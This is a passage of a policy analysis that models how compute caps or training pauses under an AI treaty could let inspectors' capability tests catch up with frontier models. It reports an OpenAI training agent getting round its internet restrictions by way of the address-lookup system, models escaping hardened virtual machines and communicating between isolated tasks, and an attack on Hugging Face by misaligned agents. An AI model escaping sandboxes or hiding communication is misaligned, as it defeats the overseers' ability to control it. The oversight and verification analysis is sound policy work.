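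Tests need only a tiny fraction of a developer's chips, so the chips freed by a cap would help inspectors less than one might expect. Inspectors lack a right to use those chips, but a treaty that capped training could reserve some for testing. Inspectors may gain more from the people a treaty would free up. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research. Some of them would need new jobs, and the inspectorate could hire them for their knowledge of how to build and test frontier models.

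The draft would also give inspectors earlier access to models. Developers would have to declare every run above 10^22 calculations before it began and hand over checkpoints on request, and inspectors could halt a run if a checkpoint showed worrying abilities. The inspectorate now gets models weeks before release, so earlier access could help it more in the first year than any change in D.

Inspectors would also have to check the cap. The draft gives them 120 days to oversee moving every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into declared buildings, and the same body would approve training runs, track new chips and police research. If this work fell on the people who build the tests, T would get longer. With D at 9.4 months, losing 15% of the test-builders' time would lengthen T from 8 months to 9.4, and the tests would stop gaining on the models. Losing a third would lengthen T to 12 months,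 and the lag would grow by about 2.6 months a year. Checking the cap therefore needs its own staff and budget from the start.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest part of enforcing a cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site that size, running at half speed, could finish a run of 10^24 calculations in under two and a half days. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular sites, although it set out to find only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that watching known sites and tracking new chips remain practical as the limit falls, but finding hidden chips does not.

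### Models just under the limit

A cap would give developers a strong incentive to train repeatedly right up to the limit. With 1% of the chips it used at the end of 2025, running at half speed, OpenAI could do about 270 training runs a year of 10^24 calculations each. MIRI's draft would require inspectors from two governments to approve each run. Under Aguirre's counting rules, a developer could train many models, discard most of them and count only the one it kept. His rules do close another gap by adding the computing power of a large teacher model to that of any small model it helped to train.

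Inspectors couldn't treat a model as safe just because it was under the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can predict what a model will do before training it, so they use computing power as a stand-in. A single invention can also sharply reduce the computing power needed. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. Their draft therefore has the inspectorate test models in the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24, partly to learn when the limits need lowering. Most of these models would be similar, so the short forecasting test could screen them.

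The draft does not restrict ways of improving a model that leave its parameters unchanged, such as prompting, because its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes them. This exemption would help inspectors, who need better prompts to elicit a model's capabilities, but developers could also use it to improve their models.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that caps on computing power become less effective as software improves. A training run of 10^24 calculations takes two years on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. If better software cuts the computation needed to a third each year, training an equally capable model on that cluster would take eight months a year from now and under three months the year after. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but then they would have to find ever smaller clusters. MIRI accepts the objection,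 and its *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large runs "a solid start" that needs restrictions on research as well. The list of restricted research in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* covers more efficient ways of developing or using AI, training spread over many small sites, approaches other than machine learning, and better AI chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing such restrictions, since they would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence reports. Barnett adds that once AI systems can do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers become far less effective. Agents are getting better at research tasks, so this objection gets stronger the longer governments wait.

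Chips would keep accumulating under a limit on single training runs. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two rival countries. As their fleets grow, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the agreed frontier, so the other has to watch more closely and spend more to do it. A cap on total computing power avoids much of this problem, but it is the most expensive kind of limit because it also restricts the chips that serve customers.

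IFP objects that slower AI could mean slower growth and later cures for diseases. A cap that moved chips from research to customers would reduce these losses, because people could make more use of existing models, but it would probably also slow the frontier least. An inspectorate with a T of 8 months would need one of the harsher caps, but one with a T of 5 months would catch up in 22 months under a cap that lengthened D by only half, to about 7 months.

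## What a pause in training would change

A training pause is an agreed halt to the training of more capable models. Unlike a compute cap, which only slows progress, a pause would stop the progress that comes from new models, and even slow test-builders would eventually catch up. But most people now calling for slower progress want something milder than a halt.

### Who wants to slow down, and how much

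In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers asked for tools that could slow all the leading companies together. They argue that society may need more time for security and oversight, but that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026), Pachocki said in September that laboratories may have to slow development as AI does more of the research and as monitoring becomes less reliable.

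Dario Amodei took up the idea the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. He argued that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

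Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has the same limit. In it, he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, and make developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days.

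Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not help work out the details. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI described pacing as joint action by the laboratories, combined with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring, and said that concrete proposals would follow soon.

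IFP considers the word "pacing" too vague, so it suggests a conditional version in which only developers that crossed a threshold would move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to wider use of AI or to safety, including society's defences. IFP leaves open which activities to cover, who should direct the freed resources and how much time governments would have to decide.

This version would help an inspectorate less than a full halt would. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this version than it does today, so D might get shorter. The slowdown also begins only after somebody has measured that a developer crossed a threshold, and inspectors who are months behind would detect that late.

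### What stops and what goes on

In a full halt, developers would start no new large training runs and suspend those under way. They would keep their finished models, including those that only their own staff can use. Outsiders have measured these models only in part, often with small token budgets. During the pause, anyone willing to pay for more tokens could get a longer time horizon from them, whether or not inspectors had measured it.

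Developers could also make finished models more capable without training them further, by writing better harnesses, giving agents more tools or having many agents work together. They would have spare chips for this, as they would under a cap.

### How long the tests need to catch up

In a pause the frontier stands still, so the catch-up formula for a cap loses its 1/D term. The pause that inspectors need is

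(L ÷ D) ÷ (1 ÷ T) = L × T/D

With a six-month lag, T at 8 months and D at 4.7:

6 × 8 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 10.2 months

The pause has to be longer than the lag because inspectors take longer to build tests for each doubling in capability than developers took to achieve it. If T, the time inspectors need per doubling, were 5 months, a pause of 6.4 months would be enough. With a twelve-month lag and a T of 8 months, the pause would have to last more than 20 months.

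If better tools and larger token budgets doubled the horizon of finished models every 24 months during the pause, the tests would gain only 1/12 of a doubling a month (1/8 − 1/24). The pause would then have to last about 15 months, or about 8 months if T is 5.

Inspectors who caught up would also fall behind again unless they got faster. If T were still 8, the lag would return to six months about 14 or 15 months after training resumed. A longer pause would let inspectors build tests ahead of the models, and each extra month of pause would keep them ahead for D ÷ (T − D) months, or about 1.4, once training resumed.

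### What to do first with the time

Inspectors should first run their existing tests on every paused model, with token budgets large enough for the scores to level off. This needs no new tasks, and inspectors can use the models' remaining failures to decide what to build. Testing one model from each of five developers for three kinds of danger, in five set-ups, would take 75 tests. At AISI's rates, these would cost $12–70 million if developers didn't supply the computing power.

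Timing people on longer tasks should start in the same week, because it is the work that agents can't speed up. If the frontier's horizon is 97 hours when the pause begins, inspectors need some tasks of perhaps 200 hours, each of which takes a skilled person five weeks. Timing three experts on each of 50 such tasks takes 30,000 hours, which would occupy about 17 people for the whole ten months. That is feasible for a treaty body, especially if agents have already checked that the tasks work.

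The third job is to shorten T, so that the gain lasts. Researchers at the developers would have less to do during a pause, and inspectors could borrow some of them to improve the tools for building tests. According to Parekh, Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are following.

### The pauses so far

OpenAI has paused training twice, for much shorter periods and for a different purpose. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for its latest deployment models. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind also stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*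 attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's own safety framework. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

OpenAI paused training again after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The agent used the system that translates web addresses, which OpenAI had not filtered tightly enough. A monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run and said it might pause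 again. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company built and how it used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

Anthropic has since delayed the first long training run (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. The table shows how far inspectors could extend their tests during each pause if T is 8 months and their longest task at the start takes 40 hours.

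| Pause | What stopped | Length | Longest task at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models | Two weeks | 42 hours |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | 11 days | 41 hours |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | 45 hours |
| Pause in the example | All training of more capable models | 10.2 months | 97 hours |

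The September pause would have been little use to inspectors even if it had lasted longer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) confirms that OpenAI stopped evaluating the models as well as training them. That was sensible after an escape, but it shows that a pause called for safety reasons can also stop the tests. A treaty would have to let testing continue in a secure environment, which inspectors would need to have ready beforehand.

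Anthropic's other experiment may be more useful. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security staff can still use it. Inspectors could run an existing test in that time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would also leave time for elicitation and some new tasks, but not a whole new suite.

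### Progress stored up for the end

During a pause, developers would keep buying chips, collecting data and thinking of better algorithms, and could use all of it in the first model they trained afterwards. If they stored up all the progress they would otherwise have made during a ten-month pause, the frontier's horizon would jump 4.5-fold on the day training resumed. Inspectors would then be ten months behind, just as if there had been no pause.

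Suppose instead that developers store up a share r of the lost progress. To have tests ready for the jump, the inspectors need a pause of

L × T ÷ (D − r × T)

| Share released at once | Pause needed at T = 8 | Pause needed at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 18 months | 9 months |
| Half | 69 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | never long enough | 32 months |

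Nobody has measured r. It would be lower if the pause also covered large experiments, because the benefits of some algorithms appear only at scale. If agents could find improvements through many small experiments, r would be higher, and they are getting better at this. I would not base a treaty on the assumption that r is below a quarter.

The best option is to end the pause in stages. Developers could resume training if they agreed to stop when a short test shows the horizon has doubled, and to continue only once inspectors have a valid test for the next doubling. At T = 8, the frontier would advance at about 59% of its old speed until the inspectors got faster. This rule resembles the thresholds in Amodei's proposed law, but it would tie them to tests as well as safeguards.

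### Training in secret

A paused developer's data centres would still be busy serving customers, so satellite photographs could not reveal a hidden training run, and someone would have to look inside. Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. A secret run at a large company would also need many people to keep quiet, and many of their colleagues have already asked for ways to slow down.

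Companies in countries outside the agreement are a harder problem. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. A ten-month pause by American companies alone would use up most or all of that lead, and inspectors would then have to test Chinese models that had kept advancing. So a pause long enough to help inspectors has to include China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests that is a long way off, although the two governments agreed in September on a hotline for AI incidents.

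In reply, IFP proposes developing ways to verify a pause before they are needed. It wants the US centre and industry to form a consortium that would prototype verification technology, run hardware test sites and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants Washington to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. This work would not make a pause possible next year, but without it neither government could tell whether the other had stopped training.

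### Money and patience

A pause would also need political support for ten months. If nothing went wrong, many people would conclude that it had been unnecessary, and finance ministries might conclude the same about the inspectorate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted companies to press ahead and police themselves. The resulting accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Congress may be more willing to act after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but that the White House may not welcome it.

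The economic cost of a pause may be lower than opponents fear, because developers could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, though that is weak evidence about a halt lasting ten months. IFP adds that without a planned slowdown, an accident could lead to a hasty one, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also prevent people from using AI for other purposes.

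A pause would also make testing cheaper, because the best model would stay the same while its price fell. At the rates of decline that Epoch AI estimated, a full cyber test that cost $940,000 at the start would cost about $130,000 to $240,000 ten months later. Member states should still commit the inspectorate's budget for the whole pause before it starts, because the expensive work of timing people comes early and would be wasted if funding stopped halfway.

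### Who decides that testing has caught up

OpenAI decided when both of its pauses began and ended. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such choices to the industry and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A pause would preserve its lead. Host governments would want their own companies to resume training, and an inspectorate would have some interest in finding that it needed more time. The UN is unlikely to settle the matter soon. A researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker expects no significant change there in the short term, because the next chance to strengthen its AI bodies comes in 2027 or 2028.

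States could reduce disputes by agreeing, before the pause begins, on the conditions for restarting training. One condition might be that inspectors have tested every paused model with a token budget large enough for its score to level off. Another could set a minimum precision, such as requiring the upper end of the estimated time horizon to be no more than 2.5 times the central estimate. METR's January 2026 suite would have met that standard for Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.3 times, but not for Opus 4.6 days later, at 5.5 times. A separate team should also be able to repeat the results.

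Conditions like these still need a default in case states disagree about whether inspectors have met them. If training restarts automatically on a fixed date, developers have a reason to delay the tests, for example by limiting access. If the pause continues until everyone agrees, one rival state can prolong it for its own advantage. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe, according to Xinhua. A treaty could apply that principle to each developer separately, letting a company restart on the fixed date only if it had given inspectors full access.
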